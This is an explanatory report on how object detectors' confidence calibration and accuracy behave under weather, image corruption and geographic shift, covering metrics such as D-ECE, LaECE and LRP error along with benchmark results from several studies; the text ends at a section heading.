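# Calibration of object detectors under weather, image corruption and geographic shift: what the benchmarks show

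## What does it mean for an object detector to be calibrated, and how is that measured?

An object detector is a program, nowadays a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box around the object, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors are used in driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars, robots and medical imaging, where other software or a person acts on the list.

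Other parts of a system use the detector's confidence scores to make decisions. A tracker, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, uses them to judge whether the object exists. A planner has to decide whether to brake for a box with a score of 0.4. In sensor fusion, where a car combines its camera with other sensors, the score determines how much weight the camera gets. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction lies ahead. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, a doctoral thesis by Küppers (2023), reports significantly better tracking after recalibrating both a detector's confidences and its estimates of how uncertain each box's position is.

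A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its boxes are right, so that about 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 are correct, and about half of those it scores at 0.5. Developers can check this easily on images from the same source as the training images. Dataset shift is a harder case. It is a difference between the training images and those the detector faces in a test or on the road, such as fog, darkness, a noisy sensor or another city. Some of these conditions fall inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which a manufacturer designs an automated driving system, and the scores have to be reliable there. Under shift, accuracy falls in almost every published test, but measured calibration error rises in some tests and falls in others. Interpreting those calibration results requires knowing exactly what the error measures.

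### Hits, false alarms and misses

A detector's network produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. A step called non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates, and the detector returns the remaining boxes with the highest confidence. On COCO, the standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, it returns up to 100 boxes per image. An evaluator then compares these boxes with those drawn by human annotators.

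A predicted box almost never matches the ground-truth box exactly, so evaluators measure how much they overlap, usually with intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Even a predicted box of exactly the right size has an IoU of only 0.5 if it sits a third of its width too far to one side.

*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard rules for matching detections to annotated objects. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with an object is above a threshold, commonly 0.5. If several detections qualify for the same object, only the most confident one matches it. Unmatched detections are false positives (false alarms), and unmatched objects are false negatives (misses). With a threshold of 0.5, a loose box around a real car with an IoU of 0.48 therefore counts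 as two errors, a false alarm and a missed car.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a detector returns 200 boxes on a test set with 150 annotated cars, and 140 of the boxes each match a different car. Its precision is 140/200, or 0.70, and its recall is 140/150, or 0.93.

### Accuracy and the operating threshold

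Both numbers depend on a confidence threshold. A deployed detector discards every detection below this threshold, which therefore determines how many objects the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises (Taylor, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). In practice, the threshold is often chosen by habit. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found a threshold of 0.7 in the official demonstration of one well-known detector and 0.3 in several studies of reliability.

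Average precision (AP) avoids the need to choose a single confidence threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall for each class, and averages the areas under the curves. The result at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is called AP50. The version that COCO made standard, usually written simply as AP, averages ten such values, at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Deformable DETR, a detector that appears in many calibration studies, reaches an AP of 44.1 on COCO in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024).

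AP's drawback is that it cannot help anyone pick a threshold. Discarding detections can only shrink the area under the curve, so AP is highest when the detector keeps every detection, including the wrong ones. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania report that COCO's validation images contain 7.3 objects on average, while ATSS, a common detector, returns 86.4 boxes per image, too many for a car to act on.

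Localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which the 2020 paper by Oksuz and colleagues develops, grades the detector at one threshold, the way a user would meet it. With $\tau$ for the IoU bar, and TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses,

$$\text{LRP}=\frac{1}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\text{TP}}\frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}\right).$$

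Each false alarm and each miss adds a full point of error. A correct box adds between 0 and 1, depending on how loosely it fits. An LRP error of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that no detection matched an object. In the example with 150 cars, there are 140 correct boxes, 60 false alarms and 10 misses. If the correct boxes have a mean IoU of 0.81, they add about 53 points in total. Dividing all the points by the 210 correct boxes, false alarms and misses gives an LRP error of (53 + 60 + 10)/210, or 0.59. Papers usually multiply this by 100. Their set-ups also vary, so comparing results across tables is risky. Kuzucu and colleagues give the same Deformable DETR an LRP error of 66.3 on COCO with the bar at 0.5, and 57.3 under their own protocol.

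LRP error rises when the score threshold is too low or too high, so the threshold that minimises it is a sensible one to use. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania found that this threshold was around 0.30 for ATSS and around 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. At those thresholds, each detector returned about six boxes per image. A box with a score of 0.5 would therefore be kept if it came from ATSS but discarded if it came from Faster R-CNN. The two detectors' scores are not on a common scale, and at most one detector's scores can be probabilities.

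### From calibrated classifiers to calibrated detectors

A classifier, which assigns a single label to a whole image, is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the predictions it makes with that confidence is correct. In the usual example, which Guo and colleagues use, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

Applying calibration to detectors requires deciding what counts as correct and which set to calculate the correct share over. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines calibration in terms of precision. For example, 90 out of 100 detections at confidence 0.9 should have the right class and meet the IoU threshold. A detector is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the measured precision and underconfident if it is lower.

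Their measure of the failure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), sorts the detections into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of detections in it:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}_j-\text{prec}_j\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of detections in bin $j$ and $n$ the total. (The original version could also bin by the position and size of the box. Later benchmarks mostly use confidence alone.)

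The 200 boxes from before can serve again. Say that 100 of them have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 80 of these are correct, while the other 100 have a mean confidence of 0.5 and 60 are correct. The gap is 0.1 in both bins, each bin carries half the weight, and

$$\text{D-ECE}=\tfrac12\,|0.9-0.8|+\tfrac12\,|0.5-0.6|=0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. Yet the detector is on average neither over- nor underconfident. Mean confidence over all 200 boxes is 0.7 and so is overall precision, because the signed gaps, +0.1 and −0.1, cancel. A D-ECE of 10 therefore gives the size of the problem and leaves its direction open, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to know whether fog makes a detector too bold or too timid. It also depends on the bins. With a single bin for all 200 boxes the error would be zero. Ten bins are common for D-ECE, though studies have used 15, 20 or 25, and Küppers and colleagues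 warn that values from different binnings do not compare directly.

A reliability diagram shows whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident in each bin. It plots precision against confidence, with a point or bar for each bin, and a perfectly calibrated detector's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the bin at 0.9 lies below the diagonal, at a height of 0.8, and the bin at 0.5 lies above it, at 0.6. The plain diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out for classifiers. A large gap may therefore rest on a handful of boxes, so a version that also plots the share of detections per bin, as Oksuz, Joy and Dokania do, is more useful.

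A detector can have a low D-ECE even if its confidence scores are useless for telling good boxes from bad. If it gave every box a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its D-ECE would be zero. A sensible benchmark therefore also reports an accuracy measure.

The measured calibration error also depends on the IoU threshold. Küppers and colleagues tested an uncorrected Faster R-CNN on COCO and found a D-ECE of 19.2 points at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5 points at 0.75. At the stricter threshold, some boxes that had counted as correct became false positives, which lowered precision and made the same confidences more overconfident.

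A decision rule that Taylor applies to driving in bad weather illustrates what a user gains from calibration. Let λ be the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability *p*, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is λ*p* for dropping it and 1 − *p* for keeping it, so the designer should keep it whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 4 the cut-off is 0.2. The rule works only if the detector's scores match the actual probabilities. If boxes with a score of 0.15 are correct half the time, the rule discards them even though their actual probability of being correct is well above the cut-off.

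### Adding the quality of the box

In D-ECE a box that barely clears the bar counts exactly as much as a perfect one. Two detectors can have the same precision and very different boxes, and the error will not separate them. In 2023 Oksuz, Joy and Dokania proposed localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) as a remedy. Confidence now has to equal precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes:

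$$\text{LaECE}=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j^c}{n^c}\,\Bigl|\,\text{conf}_j^c-\text{prec}_j^c\times\overline{\text{IoU}}{}_j^{\,c}\Bigr|.$$

The inner sum is the error for one class $c$, and the outer sum averages these errors over all $K$ classes, so a very common class cannot dominate the result.

LaECE still has an IoU bar in it, and Kuzucu and colleagues object to what the bar does. Their illustration is a street scene with two cars, for which Deformable DETR's boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With the bar at 0.5, the confidences that minimise D-ECE are 1 for the first car and 0 for the second. For LaECE they are 0.74 and 0. Either way the ideal score for the second box is the score of empty road, although there is a car in it. They therefore set the bar to zero and call the result LaECE0:

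$$\text{LaECE}_0=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j^c}{n^c}\,\Bigl|\,\text{conf}_j^c-\overline{\text{IoU}}{}_j^{\,c}\Bigr|,$$

where the mean IoU runs over every box in the bin and a box that matches no object counts as 0. The ideal confidences for the two cars are then simply 0.74 and 0.48.

The three errors can differ for the same boxes. In the example of 200 boxes, suppose the correct ones have a mean IoU of 0.85 in the high-confidence bin and 0.75 in the other, while the incorrect ones still overlap a car slightly, with mean IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2.

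| | Bin at confidence 0.9 | Bin at confidence 0.5 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE: precision | 0.80 | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| LaECE: precision × mean IoU of correct boxes | 0.68 | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| LaECE0: mean IoU of all boxes | 0.74 | 0.53 | 9.5 |

The bin at 0.5 is underconfident by D-ECE, overconfident by LaECE, and slightly underconfident again by LaECE0.

Anyone who calls a detector overconfident therefore needs to say what its confidence should match. In *Beyond Classification*, Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) give a general definition of calibration in which confidence must equal the average of a chosen function that converts overlap into a degree of correctness. Choosing a step function at the IoU threshold gives the notion behind D-ECE, and choosing the IoU itself gives the localisation-aware notion.

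Real detectors show the conflict too. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a post-hoc calibrator, a function that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence after training, so as to minimise Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO. D-ECE dropped from 12.8 to 0.9, and LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. (They computed both on detections above a confidence of 0.3, a fixed cut-off that is common in this literature and brings troubles of its own.)

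Localisation-aware errors convey more about the box than D-ECE does, but they combine detection and fit into one number. A group of boxes with confidence 0.7 can be calibrated under LaECE if they all contain pedestrians but fit them loosely, or if they fit perfectly but three in ten are empty. A planner should treat those cases differently. Precision at a modest IoU threshold remains the more natural target for judging whether something is there, and D-ECE is still used. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional detection under shift, reports both D-ECE and LaECE, and decides what counts as correct by the distance between box centres instead of by IoU.

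### Objects the detector never reports

All three errors are averages over the boxes that a detector reports. An object that the detector misses has no confidence to bin, so it contributes nothing to the error. Much of the evidence on weather and shift depends on this property.

Küppers and colleagues considered calibrating against recall but gave it up because missed objects have no score, which makes it impossible from the detector's output alone. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which predicts errors from a network's internal activity, has the same limit. It defines its error probability only for predicted boxes and counts misses separately.

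If the 200 boxes come from a test set with 150 cars, the detector finds 140 of them (93%), its LRP error is 0.59 and its D-ECE is 10 points. If the test set instead contains 1,400 cars and the detector still finds only the same 140, recall falls to 10% and LRP error rises to 0.94, but D-ECE, LaECE and LaECE0 don't change. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) ran a similar test on real output in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*. They started with a YOLOv5 detector's results on COCO and kept adding missed objects until the extra misses equalled the total of the original hits, false alarms and misses, and D-ECE stayed the same throughout.

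D-ECE measures only whether the scores on reported boxes match how often those boxes are correct, so it ignores missed objects. This is arguably not a defect, since recall measures the misses. Conde and colleagues disagree. They argue that a detector that returns no box at some spot has in effect given that spot a confidence of 0, which is as wrong as a confidence can be if a pedestrian is standing there. They call the usual notion "local" calibration and their own, which includes misses, "global". One of their global measures treats every miss as a false alarm with confidence 1. Their argument has some force for vehicles, since a planner will treat a stretch of road without boxes as free. But a global measure changes whenever recall changes, so it can't isolate changes in the scores. It therefore seems better to report a local error together with recall or LRP.

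Calibration error can mislead when read alone, because discarding detections can lower it. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would remove the whole lower bin. D-ECE would stay at 10 points while recall dropped from 93% to 53%, and if the lower bin had been the worse calibrated of the two, D-ECE would have fallen. Park and colleagues observe that this kind of metric rewards discarding nearly all predictions, and propose an alternative that averages over true objects, so that missed objects count. Such alternatives have not replaced the original metrics, and *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) still lists the neglect of missed objects among the known drawbacks of the standard pairing of D-ECE with AP. Fog and darkness have much the same effect as a raised threshold, because they push the scores of hard objects below the cut-off, and those detections no longer count towards the calibration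 error.

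## How are the shifted test sets made, and how much accuracy do detectors lose on them?

Real bad weather is difficult to photograph and label in quantity, so many tests of detectors under shift use a program to alter the images in an existing test set. The original bounding boxes still apply because the alterations don't move the objects. Experimenters can also compare each altered image with its original, which lets them attribute a drop in accuracy to the alteration. Other tests use photographs from a different dataset, a different place or real bad weather, where several things change at once.

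### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The usual method of corrupting images comes from image classification, where Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied it to detectors. The method uses 15 types of corruption in four families. The noise family contains Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a sensor that receives little light) and impulse noise (isolated pixels with wrong values). The blur family imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, motion and zooming. The weather family contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital family contains changes in contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic transform, which warps the image locally. Each corruption has severity levels from 1 to 5, set by a parameter such as the strength of the noise or the width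 of the blur.

Applying 15 types of corruption at five severity levels produces 75 corrupted versions of each image. Michaelis and colleagues did this to the 2007 test images of Pascal VOC, an older set of fairly simple photographs; the 5,000 validation images of COCO; and the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes in clear weather. They called the results Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. COCO-C contains 375,000 images. Developers can use four additional corruptions for tuning but are supposed to keep the 15 main ones out of training, because the benchmark measures how well a detector handles corruptions it hasn't been trained on.

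For each corruption $c$ and severity $s$, the evaluator computes the detector's ordinary accuracy $P_{c,s}$. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the 75 values, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that average by the accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac15\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

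$P$ is AP on COCO and Cityscapes but the more lenient AP50 on Pascal VOC, so the Pascal percentages are not strictly comparable with those on the other two datasets.

Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on Pascal-C (60% of its clean accuracy), from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO-C (50%), and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes-C (33%). Michaelis and colleagues summarise their results as a fall to 30–60% of the original performance, although the strongest detector they tried, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 65% on COCO-C.

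They point to the many small objects in Cityscapes when describing the heavy loss there, and later work supports the connection. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects named in a text prompt, on several datasets under noise and similar damage. Their robustness score was about 0.6 on the ODinW-13 collection, nearly twice the score on COCO. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small (32 by 32 pixels or less), against 42% in COCO, and half of the images in ODinW-13 contain a single object, against 12% in COCO. The two collections differ in other ways too, but within COCO, classes with larger objects also held up better under pixelation, with a correlation of 0.52.

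### What the average hides

A detector that keeps half its accuracy on average may be nearly unharmed in some conditions and nearly useless in others. In their 2023 study, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania gave every COCO validation image one random corruption at a fixed severity. Deformable DETR's AP went from 44.3 on clean images to 36.2 at severity 1, 24.0 at severity 3 and 12.2 at severity 5. Some of that last loss is unavoidable, because at severity 5 certain cars and birds are no longer visible in the picture. (Their fifteen corruptions are also not quite the same fifteen. They leave out the glass and zoom blurs and use Gaussian blur and speckle noise instead.)

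The accuracy loss also depends heavily on the type of corruption, and the size of the pixel change predicts it poorly. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact. Impulse noise sharply reduces accuracy even though it alters few pixels. On Pascal-C, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.45) between the size of the pixel change and the share of accuracy the detector kept. *VLOD-TTA* (2025), which tested vision-language detectors on COCO-C, found AP close to zero at high severity for pixelation and all three kinds of noise.

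The same severity level can also alter images by different amounts, depending on the corruption. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the corruptions with several image-quality metrics, including LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. Gaussian noise at severity 1 scores 0.33, more than JPEG compression at severity 3, which scores 0.29. The elastic transform's score falls from 0.51 at severity 2 to 0.21 at severity 3, although severity 3 is meant to be stronger. Implementations of the same corruption can differ too. Gaussian blur at severity 1 scores 0.17 in the version that the detection benchmarks use, while another popular version leaves the image unchanged at that setting.

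Becker and colleagues describe another defect in the elastic transform. It moves parts of the picture but leaves the annotated boxes where they were. A detector that correctly locates the displaced object can then fail the IoU test, so part of the measured loss of accuracy is an error in the labels. The elastic transform is one of fifteen corruptions, so this defect cannot explain the overall decline, but it affects any calibration measure that depends on IoU.

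### COCO-C and CorCOCO

Some calibration studies use CorCOCO, a smaller set with a similar name. One is *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to train better-calibrated detectors. CorCOCO applies one random corruption at one random severity to each COCO validation image, so it has about 5,000 images instead of 375,000. If the draws are spread evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, each combination gets about 67 images, too few for reliable results by type.

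The evaluator also computes AP differently on the two sets. On COCO-C it averages 75 separate APs, while on CorCOCO it computes a single AP by ranking boxes from lightly and heavily damaged images together. D-ECE on CorCOCO is pooled in the same way. If a detector is overconfident under one corruption and underconfident under another, the two can offset each other within a confidence bin, making the pooled error smaller than the error under either corruption alone. A CorCOCO figure is therefore not a substitute for a COCO-C figure, even though the accuracy losses are similar.

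### Have newer detectors closed the gap?

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a training method for robustness. It also reports COCO-C results for detectors with standard training, including models as recent as YOLOv8, a fast detector from 2023. The table lists some of these results with the 2019 results and those for two transformer detectors on CorCOCO.

| Detector | Test set | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Points lost | Share kept | Source |
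|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO-C | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, large ResNeXt | COCO-C | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO-C | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO-C | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% | *Suppress and Diversify* |
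| YOLOv8s | COCO-C | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% | *Suppress and Diversify* |
| Deformable DETR | CorCOCO | 44.0 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 54% | Munir and colleagues |
| DINO | CorCOCO | 49.0 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 56% | Munir and colleagues |

Detectors' accuracy on clean images ranges from 36 to 51 points, and every detector loses between 18 and 22 points on corrupted images. Better detectors are still more accurate on corrupted images. They also keep a larger share of their clean accuracy, but mostly because they lose about the same number of points from a higher starting accuracy.

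Michaelis and colleagues found that, for each corruption except blur, detectors lost roughly the same number of points whichever backbone they used. The backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Improvements elsewhere in the network helped less on corrupted images. Cascade R-CNN, which refines the boxes in several stages, beats Faster R-CNN with the same backbone by 4.1 points on clean images but by only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Their explanation is that a better final stage cannot recover information that the backbone has already lost.

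Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. One method adds copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture a less reliable clue than shape. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP under corruption from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes-C, with almost no loss on clean images, and from 18.2 to 20.4 on COCO-C, with a loss of 1.7 points on clean images. The method in *Suppress and Diversify* gains between 0.5 and 2.2 points on COCO-C.

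*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), the widest recent survey, evaluated 61 detectors and measured generalisation by the worst AP across all corruptions at a given severity. The corruptions included a newer group that takes scene depth into account, such as fog that thickens with distance. Over the years, this worst-case accuracy has not improved as fast as accuracy on clean images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found the usual steady decline in accuracy with increasing severity for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR.

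### Synthetic fog from a physical formula

In the common-corruption recipe, fog is one image effect among fifteen. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used a physical model for Foggy Cityscapes, which they describe in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. In uniform fog, light from an object loses the same small fraction of its strength in every metre. If β is that rate of loss per metre, the share of the light that survives a distance of ℓ metres is

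$$t=e^{-\beta\ell}.$$

Fog also scatters daylight towards the camera. This airlight, *L*, takes the place of the light that the object loses. If the object would have brightness *R* in clear air, the camera records

$$I=R\,t+L\,(1-t).$$

Visibility is the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5%. Solving $e^{-\beta\ell}=0.05$ gives $\ell=2.996/\beta$. The 2017 paper describes five densities, with β up to 0.06 per metre, but the dataset that Sakaridis and colleagues released has three, and its densest fog has a β of 0.02. That corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m. (The text of Michaelis and colleagues' paper gives 0.2 at one point, which would mean 15 m. Their table of results has the correct value.)

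With β at 0.02, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object 50 m away is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. From 100 m it is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the road behind it 0.5 and the airlight 0.9. At 50 m the car appears at 0.64 and the road at 0.75, and at 100 m they appear at 0.81 and 0.85. The contrast between them falls from 0.30 to 0.11 and then to 0.04, because the airlight adds the same amount to both while their difference is multiplied by *t*. Fog of this kind therefore hurts detection most for distant objects, which also look small and are hard to detect even on a clear day.

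The formula requires the distance from the camera to the scene at every pixel. Software can estimate depth from Cityscapes' paired camera images, but the estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour, fitted a flat surface to each patch with enough reliable depth values, and used those surfaces to fill in the remaining patches. They computed *t* for every pixel, smoothed it without blurring the edges of objects, estimated the airlight from the image and applied the formula. The boxes come unchanged from Cityscapes.

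They also checked which images were suitable for adding fog, since synthetic fog looks unconvincing in a sunny scene with sharp shadows. Of the 3,475 training and validation images with detailed labels, 550 passed, and only 52 of those were validation images. Detector studies commonly test on all 500 validation images, including those that failed this check.

Michaelis and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on clear Cityscapes images on each density:

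| β per metre | Visibility | Light surviving at 50 m | Light surviving at 100 m | AP | Share of clear-weather AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | – | 100% | 100% | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% | 18.7 | 51% |

Munir and colleagues' Deformable DETR started lower, at 26.8, and dropped to 17.3 in severe fog.

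Much of this loss comes from training, since the foggy images still contain enough information to find many of the objects that detectors miss. Training on the repainted images raised Faster R-CNN's AP in the densest fog from 18.7 to 26.2, without any foggy training images. A more direct remedy is to train with unlabeled foggy images. Taylor lists one such method from 2023 that raised AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of that study's reference detector.

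### Photographs from other sources

The remaining test sets take their images from a different source than the training set. For instance, Munir and colleagues trained a detector on Sim10k, a set of computer-generated street scenes, and tested it on real ones. The sizes below for Sim10k, Cityscapes and BDD100K come from their paper, the KITTI object count is by Sakaridis and colleagues, and the size of DAWN is from Taylor.

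| Set | Size | Origin | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k | 10,000 images, cars only | Computer-generated street scenes | Synthetic |
| KITTI | About 36,000 labelled people and vehicles | Street scenes from a moving car | Photographed |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 training and 500 validation images | Urban street scenes in clear weather | Photographed |
| BDD100K | 100,000 images, with a daylight test subset of 5,200 | Driving videos in varied weather, by day and night | Photographed |
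| Obj45K | 45,000 images, 237,000 objects | Objects365, a collection of everyday scenes with 365 classes | Photographed |
| BDD45K | 45,000 images, 543,000 objects | BDD100K | Photographed |
| BDD45K-C | Three corrupted copies of BDD45K | One random corruption per image, at severity 1, 3 or 5 | Photographed, then corrupted |
| DAWN | 1,027 images | Traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand | Photographed |
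| Foggy Driving | 101 images | Foggy roads, half from a phone in Zurich and half from the web | Photographed |

Calibration studies also draw on subsets of OpenImages, a very large collection of web photographs, and on ACDC, which has real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. MultiCorrupt, a benchmark for three-dimensional detectors that combine cameras with laser scanners, adds synthetic corruption to the data from both sensors.

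Testing a detector on a different dataset works only if both datasets label objects the same way. For Obj45K, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania matched the 80 COCO classes to those of Objects365 and dropped every image with an object from an ambiguous class. Wheelchairs, for example, have their own class in Objects365, but COCO annotators label them as chairs. For BDD45K, the detector's training set, nuImages, puts a bicycle and its rider in one box, while BDD100K has a box for each, so they used overlap to pair the BDD100K boxes and merged them. Without that step, differences in labelling would have counted as detector errors.

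Even with matched labels, switching to a new image source can lower accuracy more than heavy synthetic corruption does. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania's Faster R-CNN had an AP of 55.0 on nuImages and 23.2 on uncorrupted BDD45K images, while severity 3 corruptions on nuImages lowered it to 31.1. Munir and colleagues' Cityscapes-trained detector scored 17.3 in severe synthetic fog but 10.2 on daylight images from BDD100K. Their Sim10k-trained detector had an AP of 65.9 on generated cars and 23.5 on real ones. Unlike corrupted images, though, images from a new source have no clean versions to compare against. BDD100K may be harder than nuImages or Cityscapes for any detector, in which case the drop reflects both that difficulty and the effect of the shift.

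A shifted test set can be made by splitting a single dataset by weather or time of day. Michaelis and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Rain barely lowered AP, but many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. When they trained a detector on daytime images, its AP fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night, a loss of 28%. They could not test real fog this way because the validation set contained only 13 foggy images.

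A drop in AP also doesn't show whether a detector is missing more objects or returning more false alarms. The difference matters for calibration error, which does not count misses. Taylor reports both error rates for Oksuz, Joy and Dokania's detector on BDD45K. At its operating threshold, and with a very lenient IoU threshold of 0.1, the detector missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of the boxes it returned were false alarms.

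## What happens to confidence on corrupted and artificially foggy images?

Calibration error can rise or fall on corrupted and foggy images, even for a single type of detector. For Deformable DETR in synthetic fog, it rises in one study and falls in another.

The simplest evidence comes from uncalibrated detectors, which keep the confidence scores that ordinary training gave them. Munir and colleagues (2023) measured three transformer detectors on CorCOCO and one on Foggy Cityscapes. *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, covers Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a single-stage detector. Both papers use the densest of the three fog levels. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR using LaECE0, a measure that compares confidence with the fit of the box.

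The studies also use different confidence thresholds. For D-ECE, they usually discard detections with a confidence below 0.3, while AP still counts the 100 most confident boxes per image. Kuzucu and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises LRP error on validation images from the same source as the training data, and keep it for the shifted images. This is labelled the LRP threshold in the table. Each arrow goes from the result on ordinary test images to the result on shifted ones.

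| Detector | Trained on | Shifted test set | Threshold | Accuracy | Calibration error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | COCO | CorCOCO | 0.3 | AP 44.0 → 23.9 | D-ECE 12.8 → 10.8 | Munir and colleagues, 2023 |
| UP-DETR | COCO | CorCOCO | 0.3 | AP 37.1 → 19.9 | D-ECE 25.5 → 27.5 | Munir and colleagues, 2023 |
| DINO | COCO | CorCOCO | 0.3 | AP 49.0 → 27.3 | D-ECE 15.5 → 13.2 | Munir and colleagues, 2023 |
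| Deformable DETR | COCO | COCO-C | LRP | LRP error 57.3 → 71.5 | LaECE0 12.7 → 14.6 | Kuzucu and colleagues |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | LRP | LRP error 57.2 → 80.2 | LaECE0 20.3 → 21.4 | Kuzucu and colleagues |
| FCOS | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 0.3 | AP50 44.9 → 20.4 | D-ECE 15.1 → 18.4 | Munir and colleagues, 2022 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 0.3 | AP50 38.3 → 22.7 | D-ECE 16.2 → 8.4 | Munir and colleagues, 2022 |
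| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 0.3 | AP 26.8 → 17.3 | D-ECE 13.8 → 19.5 | Munir and colleagues, 2023 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | LRP | LRP error 57.2 → 69.4 | LaECE0 20.3 → 18.5 | Kuzucu and colleagues |

Accuracy gets worse in all nine rows. Calibration error rises in five and falls in four.

The size of the accuracy loss doesn't predict whether calibration error rises or falls. On CorCOCO, the three detectors keep between 54% and 56% of their AP, yet D-ECE falls by 2.0 points for Deformable DETR and 2.3 for DINO, and rises by 2.0 for UP-DETR. In dense fog, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN both keep 59% of their AP50, but D-ECE rises by 5.7 points for Deformable DETR and falls by 7.8 points, or about half, for Faster R-CNN. Judged by D-ECE alone, Faster R-CNN would appear to improve in fog despite its loss of accuracy.

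### How stable is the direction?

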